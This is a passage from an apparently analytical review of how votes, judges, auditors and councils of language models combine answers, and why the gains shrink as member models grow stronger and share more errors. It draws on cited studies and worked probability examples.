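A vote uses the models' answers, which a router doesn't have when it chooses, but it can still be wrong on many questions that some model in the pool answers correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 legal questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5% and a vote scored 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote was therefore wrong on 43 questions that at least one model had answered correctly.

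The researchers blame shared errors. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But the models' scores also varied widely. The weakest scored 57.7%, and its vote counted as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The vote still scored almost ten points higher than the average member, which scored 74.6%.

Manrique and colleagues take the 98.4% to mean that the collective "knows" the answer, but the figure can't show this. If 15 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The real models did better than guessing overall, since all 15 were right on 95 questions. But on the hardest questions, a lone right answer may be luck. On 22 questions, only one to three models were right, fewer than the average of 3.75 expected from 15 random guesses.

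There were only five questions that all 15 models got wrong, and most of these failures may have more to do with the test than with the models' knowledge of law. According to the researchers, the models probably missed one question because it depended on a document that wasn't in the prompt, another because it was ambiguous, and a third because legal doctrine is divided on the issue. In the other two, the right option was "both" or "none of the above", which models tend to avoid.

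### Finding a right answer in the minority

To recover more of the coverage, a method has to recognise a right answer that most members did not give. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) trained a scorer to do this for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. The scorer used measures such as each answer's similarity to the other answers, ratings of its reasoning, and the stated confidence and past accuracy of the model that gave it. It learned how these measures relate to correctness from about 3,200 questions with known answers, then picked the answer it scored as most likely to be right.

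On 800 new questions from four benchmarks, the scorer averaged 60.3%, compared with 55.6% for the best single model on each benchmark and 52.2% for a vote. Kallem does not report pool coverage, so it is unclear how much of the possible gain the scorer achieved. The paper also contains errors that make its results hard to trust. It describes a sample of 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which has only 817, and in one of its examples "most models" repeat a myth while two others do not, which is impossible with three models.

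Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, compare the members' reasoning in more detail. Their program splits each solution into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, producing a tree that branches wherever the solutions diverge. At each branching point, another model, the auditor, reads the steps before it and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses a branch. In the train question, the auditor would compare "convert the arrival time" with "subtract the two times as given", without reading the rest of each solution.

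The researchers trained the auditor on pairs of right and wrong branches, balanced so that the more popular branch was not reliably the right one. They then separated questions where the majority was right from those where only a minority was. These are the percentages each method answered correctly on school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (AMC):

| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
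|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Judge that reads whole solutions | 89.6 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| Model that solves the problem again | 76.9 | 34.7 | 75.0 | 3.6 |
| Auditor | 97.3 | 65.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 |

On GSM8K, the auditor chose the right answer on 65.4% of the questions where only a minority had it, and a wrong answer on 2.7% of the questions where the majority was right. It therefore beats a majority vote unless questions with a right majority outnumber those with only a right minority by more than 24 to 1. The ordinary judge corrected only 6.7% of the wrong majorities and overturned 10.4% of the right ones, so it would do worse than a vote on most sets of questions.

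Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, the auditor beat a vote by about 3 points on average. With the strongest model tested, on GSM8K, its lead was only 0.4 to 0.7 points, because the vote was already right more than 92% of the time. All the models were small, and the auditor had trained on similar problems. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor can do little when no member has the right answer.

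In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read eight solutions and write its own. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, a single answer was right 35.7% of the time, a vote among eight 45.9% and the trained model 50.0%. At least one solution in the pool was right on 61.4% of problems, so the trained model closed about a quarter of the gap between the vote and that ceiling.

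### Answers that no member gave

That model can exceed the ceiling because it writes its own solution, and so can a council's chair. On the train question, one member might fail to convert the arrival time but subtract correctly and get 7:35, while another might convert it but subtract incorrectly and get 6:25. A chair that took the conversion from one and the arithmetic from the other would get the correct answer, 6:35, which neither member had given. Members of a discussion could do the same, so β calculated from their first answers does not limit the accuracy of their final vote.

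Some systems are designed to handle questions that no member answers correctly. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a visual-puzzle solver whose judges may combine parts of several flawed solutions into a new one. But the judges write the new solution directly as a finished grid, so the system has no program it can run to check it.

When a chair answers correctly although every member was wrong, it may have solved the problem itself rather than combined their answers. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, the trained chair scored 17.0%, while at least one of the eight solutions it read was correct on only 16.1% of the problems. But the chair could reason at length before answering, and the model that wrote the solutions could not. The model from which the chair was trained scored 22.5% on the same problems when it used extended reasoning and read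 no solutions.

Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, tested a model with 4 billion parameters on 60 problems from two mathematics competitions. The model either read four candidate solutions before answering or, as a control, solved the problem from scratch. Both conditions used the same settings and the same limit on reply length.

| Right answers among the four candidates | Vote | Model that reads the candidates | Same model solving afresh |
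|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 15.5% | 27.7% |
| One | 15.6% | 67.2% | 43.0% |
| Two or more | 96.0% | 88.7% | 59.7% |

The last column shows that the wrong candidates made the model less accurate, so the 15.5% in the first row isn't evidence that it built right answers out of wrong ones. It wrote about 1,700 tokens when it read the candidates, compared with 8,300 when it worked alone, so it may have cut its reasoning short. On one of the competitions, 84.5% of its wrong answers repeated a candidate's answer, compared with 37.1% of the wrong answers from fresh attempts. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because solutions to unrelated problems also lowered its accuracy.

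The second row, where exactly one candidate was right, is more encouraging for a chair. Reading the candidates worked far better than voting, although its lead over solving the problem afresh could be due to chance. The loss in the first row was barely statistically significant and depends on about 20 problems where the two methods differed. Stronger models might also make better use of wrong solutions.

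Models can combine partial answers when the task requires it. Farmanfarmaian built problems whose answer was the sum of two numbers, each of which appeared in a different wrong candidate answer. The model got 76.7% of these right with the candidates and none without them. Ordinary questions can seldom be split this way. On about 1% of questions in *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a model that merged several answers was right when all of them were wrong. The model was not given the original question, which makes it less likely that it solved the problem afresh, though the answers would often have revealed the question.

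Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect such answers. Let *k* be the share of questions the group gets right when at least one member was right, and *s* the share it gets right when none was. Then

group accuracy = (1 − β)k + βs.

With β at 5% and *s* at 15.5%, the second term adds less than 0.8 points. To pass the 95% ceiling, the group would have to miss fewer than about one in 120 of the questions that at least one member got right. A group could therefore solve many of the questions that every member got wrong and still score below the ceiling.

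A better test would record every member's first answer and look only at the questions that all of them missed. It would compare the group's score on those questions with the score the chair's model gets by solving them afresh with the same amount of computation. For a discussion, the control would be a group whose members revise their answers alone. The questions should not be multiple choice, and someone should check the official answers, since faulty questions will be common among those that every model misses.

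Such a test could need around 3,500 questions if β is 5%, because by Miller's formula, detecting a difference like the one between 15.5% and 27.7% takes up to about 175 all-wrong questions. If a chair were 20 points more accurate than a fresh attempt on the all-wrong questions, that advantage would add one point to overall accuracy at a β of 5%, and 2.5 points at the 12.7% all-wrong rate of the science questions without options.

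## Why the gain shrinks as the members improve

Misaghi and colleagues found that their strongest council gained the least over its members, and concluded that consensus has diminishing returns as models improve. This pattern could have several causes. Better members make fewer mistakes, so the group has less to correct. The remaining mistakes may be ones that other good models also make. And when one member is much better than the rest, the weaker members can outvote it or weaken its answer.

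The remedy depends on why the gain shrank. If the members have no mistakes left to correct, harder questions will bring the gain back. If they share their remaining mistakes, the group needs different models or new information. If weak members are the problem, the group needs fewer of them.

### The break-even condition

According to the gain identity, a group breaks even with a member of accuracy *a* when the ratio of its rescue rate to its loss rate equals the member's odds of being right:

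r/l = a/(1 − a).

A member that is 75% accurate gives 3 right answers for each wrong one. That ratio rises to 9 at 90% accuracy and 49 at 98%, so the group has more right answers to lose for each wrong one it could correct. At 98%, a group that corrects half of the member's wrong answers is still less accurate than the member alone if it loses more than about 1% of the right ones.

If *r* and *l* stayed fixed while the members improved, the gain would be *r* − *a*(*r* + *l*), which falls linearly as member accuracy *a* rises. At the flagship council's rates of *r* = 67.6% and *l* = 2.2%, each extra point of member accuracy would reduce the gain by 0.7 points, and the gain would reach zero at 96.8% accuracy.

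Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves a version of this for repeated discussion. Suppose each round corrects wrong answers at a constant rate *r* and turns right ones wrong at a constant rate *l*, where *r* + *l* is at most 1. The members' accuracy then moves towards *r*/(*r* + *l*) without passing it. With *r* at 30% and *l* at 5%, that limit is 85.7%. Members that start at 70% rise to 75.5% after one round, while those that start at 95% fall to 91.8%. The proof assumes that a member's chance of changing its answer doesn't depend on how many others disagree with it, although experiments on discussion show that it does.

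In a vote, better members also improve the rates, because a member that errs has more accurate colleagues to outvote it. These are the results for five independent voters choosing between two options:

| Each voter right | Vote right | Gain in points | Rescue rate | Loss rate | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68.3% | 8.3 | 47.5% | 17.9% | 21% |
| 70% | 83.7% | 13.7 | 65.2% | 8.4% | 46% |
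| 80% | 94.2% | 14.2 | 81.9% | 2.7% | 71% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 9.1 | 94.8% | 0.4% | 91% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 4.9 | 98.6% | 0.05% | 98% |

The last column is the gain divided by the voter's error rate, so it already subtracts the new errors that the vote introduces. As the voters become more accurate, the gain rises to a peak of 14.7 points at 76% accuracy and then falls, while the share of errors removed keeps growing. The gain shrinks because more accurate voters make fewer errors to correct, even though the vote removes almost all of them at 95% accuracy.

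Repeated sampling from real models also shows a smaller gain in points alongside a larger share of errors removed. When Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, it added 17.9 points to PaLM-540B's score in school mathematics and removed 41% of its errors. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tried it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, using a second model to pick the most consistent answer. One sample scored 98.0%, three scored 99.2% and 15 scored 99.6%. Going from one sample to 15 added only 1.6 points but removed 80% of the errors. The tests differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

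Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained more steadily than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose accuracy on the same test improved up to about ten samples and slipped after 15. Loo attributes this to the larger model's samples agreeing so closely that aggregation had little to correct, rather than to better use of extra samples. Loo also argues that extra samples can make a strong model worse, but the evidence for that is weak. Flash-Lite answered 250 questions, so its gain of 0.4 points on another test, HotpotQA, amounts to one question, and a slight decline could be just as small. A stronger argument against extra samples is that 15 of them use about 15 times as many tokens as one.

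The table assumes independent errors. Turkmen and colleagues' formula gives the lowest error that a group of unlimited size can reach when its members' errors are correlated. With a hidden correlation of 0.55, such a group removes 5.8 points of error when its members err 10% of the time and 3.7 points when they err 5% of the time. If the correlation also rose to 0.9 as the members improved, the group with 5% error would remove only 0.9 points. Growing similarity could therefore shrink the gain much faster than having fewer mistakes to correct does.

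### Three councils of different strength

The three medical councils answered the same vignettes, which makes them a small test of the claim.

| | Flagship | Fast | Open-source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | 90.75% | 86.5% | 83.25% |
| Council | 95% | 96% | 91% |
| Gain over average member (95% interval) | 4.25 (0.45 to 8.05) | 9.5 (5.31 to 13.59) | 7.75 (4.17 to 11.33) |
| Rescue rate | 68% | 80% | 52% |
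| Loss rate | 2.2% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Share of errors removed | 46% | 70% | 46% |
| Best member | 95% | 95% | 92% |
| Gain over best member | 0 | +1 | −1 |

The flagship council gained least. The researchers write that the open-source models benefited most, but their figures show a larger gain for the fast models. The gain therefore didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose. It was largest for the council whose members had middling accuracy, as it would be on the curve for independent voters, but three points with overlapping intervals can't establish the shape of a curve.

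The flagship council gained 5.25 points less than the fast council, partly because it had fewer errors to correct. The flagship council would have gained 6.1 points with the fast council's rescue and loss rates, and the fast council would have gained 7.2 points with the flagship council's rates. Depending on the calculation, the smaller number of errors accounts for about 3.0 to 3.5 points of the difference, and the different rates account for the rest.

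The rescue rates don't fall as the models get stronger, either. The flagship council rescued 68% of its members' mistakes, and the open-source council rescued 52%. On balance, both removed the same share of errors. If the open-source council had matched the flagship council's rates, it would have gained 9.5 points instead of 7.75.

The spread in the members' accuracy may explain the gains better than their overall accuracy does. Accuracy spanned 11 points among the flagship members, 17 among the open-source members and 22 among the fast members, and the gains rose in the same order. The weakest members accounted for most of the rescues. Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 73% alone, accounted for 24 of the fast council's 43, and DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 235B together accounted for 31 of the open-source council's 35. Measured against its average member, the flagship council would have gained 4.25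 points just by matching its best member, the fast council 8.5 and the open-source council 8.75. Those amounts make up nearly all of the gains in the table.

Under the second judge, the gains over the average member were 6.0, 10.75 and 9.5 points, in the same order as before. Each council also beat its best member, by 2, 2 and 1 points. These results support the idea that good members leave less room for improvement, but they don't show that the gain declines steadily, or that a council corrects a smaller share of mistakes when its members are strong.

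### Harm, and the cost of weak colleagues

The safety results offer a second test, with more errors to count.

| | Flagship | Fast | Open-source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' harmful answers | 22.5% | 31.75% | 38.5% |
| Council's harmful answers | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| Reduction in points | 12.5 | 15.75 | 16.5 |
| Share of harm removed | 56% | 50% | 43% |
| Reduction in points, second judge | 14.25 | 17.5 | 9.0 |

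According to the first judge, councils with safer members reduced harm by a smaller amount but removed a larger share of it. Independent voters show the same pattern above 76% accuracy, although the members' average safety was below that level in two of the three councils. According to the second judge, the open-source council had the smallest reduction, so the reductions no longer follow that order. The two judges agreed only moderately about harm, so the ranking of the councils is uncertain, but the flagship council did not remove the smallest share under either judge.

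Two members were safer alone than with their councils. GPT-5.2 Pro gave harmful answers to 7% of the vignettes and the flagship council to 10%, a difference small enough to be chance. The gap was wider in the fast group, where GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 9% and its council to 16%. The fast council made one of GPT-5.2's nine harmful answers safe but replaced eight of its 91 safe answers with harmful ones. Its rescue rate was therefore 11% and its loss rate 8.8%, a ratio of 1.3. A council needs a ratio of 10 to break even with a member that is safe 91% of the time.

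Misaghi and colleagues suggest that deliberation may dilute a strong answer when the other members are less capable. Suppose, for example, that a strong model answers true-or-false questions by majority vote with two other models, each independently right 75% of the time. The other two outvote its mistakes when both are right, which happens 56.25% of the time, and overturn its right answers when both are wrong, which happens 6.25% of the time. Because the first rate is nine times the second, the strong model gains from the vote only if it is right less than nine times as often as it is wrong, which means an accuracy below 90%. At 80% it would rise to 86.3%, but at 95% it would fall to 91.9%.

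The other three fast models pooled with GPT-5.2 were weak in this sense, giving harmful answers to 25%, 38% and 55% of the vignettes. An eight-to-one split has a probability of about 4% if rescues and losses are equally likely, so one such result among 12 members could be luck. The second judge also found less harm in GPT-5.2's answers (13% against 21%), but it scored the same answers, so its result can't rule out luck in how the models happened to answer.

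The treatment plans give further support. GPT-5.2's plans were complete on 85% of vignettes and its council's on 75%, while GPT-5.2 Pro's were complete on 90% and the flagship council's on 80%. Yet the councils kept every correct diagnosis these two models made. A chair can adopt a diagnosis whole, but it can list only five next steps and is instructed to favour points on which the members agree. If only the strongest member lists a necessary step, the chair may leave it out.

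Misaghi and colleagues propose a similar explanation for a change in the type of harm. Answers that were harmful only because they omitted something made up 60% of the councils' harmful answers and 45% of the individual models'. Councils gave such answers less often, in about 10 of every 100 answers compared with 14 for individual models, but the share rose because unsafe recommendations fell even faster.

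### One group, two versions of a model

In *Learning Adaptive Deliberation Control for Reliable Recognition with Multi-Agent Language Models*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) kept the group's design the same while changing the model. The group has four copies of one model. One proposes an answer, one challenges it, one weighs the arguments and one coordinates. A small trained controller adjusts each copy's instructions during the discussion, which lasts up to six rounds. The tasks were identifying legal holdings (LawQA), calculating from financial reports (FinQA) and answering two sets of questions about images (MMBench and MMStar). Each of the four tasks had 250 questions, which every system answered twice.

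One comparison was between a group made from Qwen3.5 and a single copy of its successor, Qwen3.6. "Recovered" means only the group was right, and "lost" means only Qwen3.6 was.

| Task | Qwen3.6 alone | Recovered | Lost | Net, out of 500 | r/l | Needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawQA | 77.2% | 22 | 42 | −20 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| FinQA | 57.4% | 92 | 25 | +67 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| MMBench | 74.0% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
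| MMStar | 49.4% | 91 | 70 | +21 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

On MMBench, the group scored the same as the newer model alone. It recovered 38.5% of the model's 130 wrong answers and lost 13.5% of its 370 right ones, which is 50 answers in each case. On LawQA, the group also recovered wrong answers at a higher rate than it lost right ones, but it scored lower than the newer model.

These counts can't show how much Qwen3.6 would gain from joining a group, because the group contained only the older model. Comparing each version with a group of its own copies is cleaner:

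| Task | Qwen3.5 alone | Group's gain | Qwen3.6 alone | Group's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 47.4% | +6.2 | 49.4% | +9.4 |
| FinQA | 57.0% | +13.8 | 57.4% | +14.4 |
| LawQA | 59.0% | +14.2 | 77.2% | −2.4 |
| MMBench | 65.6% | +8.4 | 74.0% | +2.2 |

When the results are sorted by accuracy alone, the gain rises from 6 points at 47% to about 14 points between 57% and 59%, then falls below zero at 77%. Some of this pattern may come from differences between the tasks. But the newer version's gain was much smaller on LawQA and MMBench, the two tasks where it was clearly better than the older one, and didn't shrink on the two tasks where the versions were about equally accurate.

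Having fewer mistakes to correct can't fully explain the result on LawQA. The group corrected 75 of Qwen3.5's 205 wrong answers and made 4 of its 295 right answers wrong. At those rates, Qwen3.6, which was 77.2% accurate on its own, would have gained about 7 points. Instead it lost 2.4 points (95% range −6.0 to 1.4). The group must have corrected a smaller share of Qwen3.6's mistakes, made a larger share of its right answers wrong, or both. Qwen3.6's remaining mistakes may have been harder for its own copies to detect. The controller, which Liu and colleagues trained on a Gemini model and left unchanged for both Qwen versions, may also have suited Qwen3.5 better. The groups typically used 14 to 19 times as many tokens as one answer, so some of the gains may come from extra computation.

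### Stronger models share more of their errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues, and separately Goel and colleagues, compared different models and found that more accurate ones make more similar mistakes. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) measured how often three copies of one model are all wrong about the same thing, and how that changes as the models improve. This measure is closer to what limits a group.

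The experiment used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on hints from the others. Each of four players had a hidden convention for interpreting hints. For some, a hint about colour meant "play the newest card it touches" and a hint about rank meant "keep these cards", while for others the meanings were reversed. A player who misjudges a teammate's convention gives misleading hints. Five language models read transcripts of the first two rounds of 250 games and stated which convention each player used, four times per game.

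The table covers only teammates who had received a hint, since the others gave the models no evidence. The last column gives the equivalent number of independent observers, calculated as ln(all-wrong rate)/ln(error rate), where the all-wrong rate is how often all three copies fail. It would be 3 if the copies failed independently and 1 if they always failed together.

| Model | One copy wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Worth in independent observers |
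|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.4% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.11 |

From the weakest model to the strongest, a single copy's error rate fell by almost two thirds, but the rate at which all three copies were wrong fell by less than half. The difference between the two rates is the most that any method of choosing among the three answers could gain. It is 16.6 points for GPT-5.4-mini and only 2.5 for Opus 5.5. If Opus 5.5's copies had made errors independently, the difference would have been about 11 points, so shared errors removed far more of the possible gain than higher accuracy did.

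Beaumaster and Schrater explain this by distinguishing questions on which a model is unsure, where some copies answer correctly and others don't, from its blind spots, where every copy gives the same wrong answer. A better model may be unsure less often without having fewer blind spots.

For example, suppose a model always fails on 10% of true-or-false questions and fails on the rest 20% of the time. Its error rate is 28%, and a vote among three copies lowers it to 19.4%. An improved version still fails on the same 10% but always gets the rest right. Its error rate is 10%, and a vote doesn't change it. The data fit this account. When one copy of GPT-5.4-mini misread a hinted teammate, the other three copies all did so 41% of the time, compared with 78% for Opus 5.5.

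Most of the shared failure came from some teammates being harder to read than others. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which only a teammate's difficulty and a language model's accuracy affect the chance of an error. This accounted for how often copies of GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku 4.5 failed together. Copies of Opus 5.5 failed together 1.66 times as often as the statistical model predicted, and the excess grew with accuracy across the language models in between.

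Combining different models removed that excess, but not the difficulty that all models shared. In teams of three drawn from the four Claude models, individual observers misread hinted teammates 17.4% of the time, compared with 11.5% for Opus 5.5. Yet all three observers were wrong together only 7.5% of the time, less often than three copies of Opus 5.5. More reasoning didn't help. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens per answer but was no more accurate on hinted teammates, and three of its copies were equivalent to 1.10 independent observers.

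Part of the shared error came from the prompt. About a quarter of teammates had received no hint, and most answers for them were "A", the convention that the prompt listed first. When Beaumaster and Schrater swapped the definitions of the two labels, the default answer mostly remained "A". Even for teammates with a hint, three copies were worth only 1.08 to 1.51 observers.

Shared errors also hurt the team in play, because a teammate's most important cards are usually lost only if all three observers misread that teammate. With five lives, every team of copies did worse than a team with independent errors at the same accuracy, by 0.15 to 0.19 on a scale where 0 is a team that ignores conventions and 1 is a team that knows them all.

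People show the same pattern, but more weakly. Beaumaster and Schrater examined data from thousands of people who labelled images, judged emotions in video clips or forecast world events. If people erred independently, the rate at which three of them all failed would have been 2.7 to 46 times lower in the most accurate groups than in the least accurate. It was 1.6 to 3.8 times lower. This suggests that some of the effect comes from the questions, and that any good judge's remaining mistakes will tend to fall on the hard ones.

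The study used one game and one style of prompt, and its observers did not vote or confer. It is good evidence that accuracy can rise much faster than the room for copies to correct one another, but the exact figures may not hold for medical or mathematical questions.

### A threshold at 45%?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) claim that coordination stops helping once a single model succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They tested agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, on work such as web research and software repair. They compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 configurations of model, task and organisation, and gave both sides the same total computation.

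The threshold comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all the results. Its coefficients are +0.040 for the number of agents and −0.236 for the number of agents multiplied by the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The two effects cancel when that success rate is 0.040/0.236, or 0.17, standard deviations above average, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%.

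The negative term is statistically clear, with a 95% interval from −0.396 to −0.076, so the gain did tend to shrink as single agents improved. The threshold's location is much less certain, because the interval for the +0.040 term is −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the other term were known exactly, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

Results for the six benchmarks, averaged over the models, don't divide neatly at 45% either:

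| Benchmark | Single agent | Best kind of group | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 34.7% | +2.9 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35.0% | +0.6 |
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +28.2 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 51.1% | −1.1 |
| Game planning (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | −22.2 |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | 66.4% | +3.5 |

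Office tasks had the highest single-agent success rate and still gained slightly. On command-line tasks, where single-agent success was well below the threshold, the best kind of group barely gained and a group under a central coordinator lost 6.6 points. Kim, Gu and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two large effects to how easily the work can be divided, a reason that doesn't involve accuracy. Agents can research a company's filings, news and operations separately and then combine what they find. In the planning game, each step depends on the one before, so dividing the work mostly adds messages.

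A later test also found no benefit below the threshold. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) examined agents that help customers under a written policy, and the single agent was the better choice at every level of capability. The customer supplies information one turn at a time, so a group can't divide the work in advance. But only two of the tested combinations were clearly below 45%, and one tie near the threshold became a 10-point gain for the group when a different program played the customer.

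The threshold doesn't apply to votes on separate answers, which avoid two problems in Kim, Gu and colleagues' experiments. There, every message took computation away from the task, and a mistake at one step could spoil the following ones. Five independent voters gain most from voting when each is 76% accurate, and the medical councils outperformed their average member at accuracies of 83% to 91%.

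### When strong models still gain

A model that no longer benefits from deliberation on easier questions can still benefit on harder ones. Qwen3.6 lost 2.4 points from deliberation on LawQA, where it was right 77% of the time on its own, and gained 14.4 on FinQA, where it was right 57% of the time. Qwen3.5's group gained 17.7 points on financial questions that needed several steps and 10.4 on those that needed one. A benchmark on which a new model makes few errors is therefore a poor test of whether a group would help it with harder work.

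But discussion doesn't help with every kind of hard question. On MMStar, Qwen3.5's group gained 15.9 points on mathematics and lost 9.5 on recognising the overall content of an image. Liu and colleagues suggest that deliberation works best when there are intermediate steps to check. A copy can find the wrong line in another copy's calculation, but if both misperceive an image, there are no comparable steps to inspect. Each category had only about 40 questions, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

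Stronger models may also gain more when each member has different information. In Anthropic's test, which split the facts among members, groups of the strongest model, Mythos 5, did far better than groups of most other models. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave a similar task to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. Each of five copies saw shared facts that favoured a wrong candidate and a few private facts that favoured the right one. After discussion, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among four candidates, although a single copy with all the facts scored 92.5%. All five copies mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of cases.

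A model that is better at the task doesn't necessarily share the information it was given. DeepSeek-R1-14B, a larger model that reasons at length before answering, solved all 50 test problems when one copy had all the facts and none when the facts were split among copies. 94% of its text was reasoning that the other copies couldn't read.

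## Different models, or more answers from the best one

Someone who can afford nine answers can ask nine models once each or ask the strongest model nine times. Asking the strongest model nine times keeps the average answer good, but many of the same mistakes recur across runs. Different models share fewer mistakes, but the weaker ones can outvote the strongest when it is right.

Ideally, a comparison would give both options the same budget in money or computation. Most studies match only the number of answers, although models differ in price and in how much text they generate. Some, like the eye-disease study, compare the pooled answer with a single answer from the best member.

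### How good the other members must be

Suppose a model that is right 90% of the time votes on true-or-false questions with two models that are each right 70% of the time, and all three err independently. When the strong model is right, the others outvote it if both are wrong, which happens 9% of the time. When it is wrong, they correct it if both are right, which happens 49% of the time. The vote is right

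0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 86.8%

of the time, so the strong model would do better alone. If the two partners are also 90% accurate, the vote is right 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 97.2% of the time.

In general, two partners of accuracy *q* improve on a model of accuracy *a* only if (q/(1 − q))² is greater than a/(1 − a), so the 75% partners in the earlier example only broke even with a 90% model. The partners' accuracy must exceed about 81% to improve on a 95% model, and 87.5% to improve on a 98% model.

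Giving better members more weight prevents the loss. When errors are independent, the best weight for each vote is the logarithm of the member's odds of being right, which is 2.20 for the 90% model and 0.85 for each 70% model. The two weaker models have a combined weight of 1.69, so they can never outvote the strong one. The group is then right 90% of the time, the same as the strong model alone, so the two extra answers add cost without improving accuracy.

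More runs of the strong model would help a little, depending on how often they repeat its mistakes. Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between runs of one model and 0.42 between different models. Suppose three voters are each right 90% of the time. On a share of questions equal to the correlation, they all give the same answer, which is right 90% of the time, and on the rest they answer independently. Their majority vote is then right 91.4% of the time at a correlation of 0.80 and 94.2% at 0.42. Adding different models that are equally accurate therefore helps much more than adding runs, but adding models that are right only 70% of the time can make the vote less accurate than the strong model alone.

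### When one model is clearly the best

The best-known case against mixing different models is *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025). In a mixture of agents, several models answer a question and another model, the aggregator, writes one response from their answers. The researchers replaced the different models with repeated answers from the best one and called the result Self-MoA.

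The first test used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of everyday instructions on which a GPT-4-based judge compares each response with one from GPT-4. The best of six open models, WizardLM-2, had a win rate of 53.1% alone, and the other five had 25.4% to 43.9%. Combining one answer from each of the six raised the win rate to 59.1%, while combining six answers from WizardLM-2 raised it to 65.7%. Comparing the mixture only with a single answer from WizardLM-2 would not have shown that more answers from the best model helped more than mixing models did.

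To see how much quality and variety each matter, Li and colleagues tested about 70 combinations of three small models at several temperatures. They measured quality by the members' mean accuracy and diversity by the effective number of distinct responses, then fitted a straight-line formula to the group's score. An increase of one standard deviation had these effects, in points:

| Test | Higher quality | More diversity |
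|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | +2.6 | +1.8 |
| Predicting what code does (CRUX) | +4.5 | +1.4 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | +4.7 | +2.8 |

Diversity helped on all three tests when quality stayed the same. But making the group more diverse usually meant adding weaker models, and the lower quality hurt results more than the added diversity helped.

Each of the three models was the best at one of the tests, which should favour a mixture. When the questions came equally from all three tests, the best mixture scored 60.0%, and six answers from the best all-round model scored 59.7%. Using the best model for each test scored 62.7% with the same aggregator, so matching the model to the question raised the score far more than mixing did. The aggregator also limited the mixtures' scores. On mathematics it scored 53.8% alone, and all 13 mixtures it combined did worse than a single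 answer from the mathematics specialist.

These were small models from 2024, but Chen found a similar problem with newer ones. He took all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models and compared each group's vote with its best member. On hard multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), the vote was 10 points less accurate on average. On an easier mix of questions, it was 2 points less accurate.

The 15 models ranged from Claude Opus 4.8 to cheap models such as GPT-5-nano, and every vote counted equally. Few people would choose a group at random from such a range, so the result is stronger evidence against careless mixing than against mixing good models. But a deliberately chosen group can have the same problem. In the medical council that included GPT-5.2, weaker models made the group's answers less safe than GPT-5.2's own.

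### When the members are about equally good

Chen therefore ran a second comparison with six models that scored between 74% and 86.5% on the hard questions. The comparison was between groups of three different models and three answers from the best model, so both sides had the same number of answers. The mixed groups scored 2.7 points higher on average.

Chen repeated the comparison 60 times, dividing the same answers differently each time, and the mixed groups scored 1.0 to 5.0 points higher every time. The 60 repeats reuse the same questions and models, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 separate experiments. Another way of combining the answers gave a smaller gain that could have been due to chance. On competition mathematics, where the different models' errors correlated at 0.59 instead of 0.42, the mixed groups led by 2.0 points, which could also have been due to chance.

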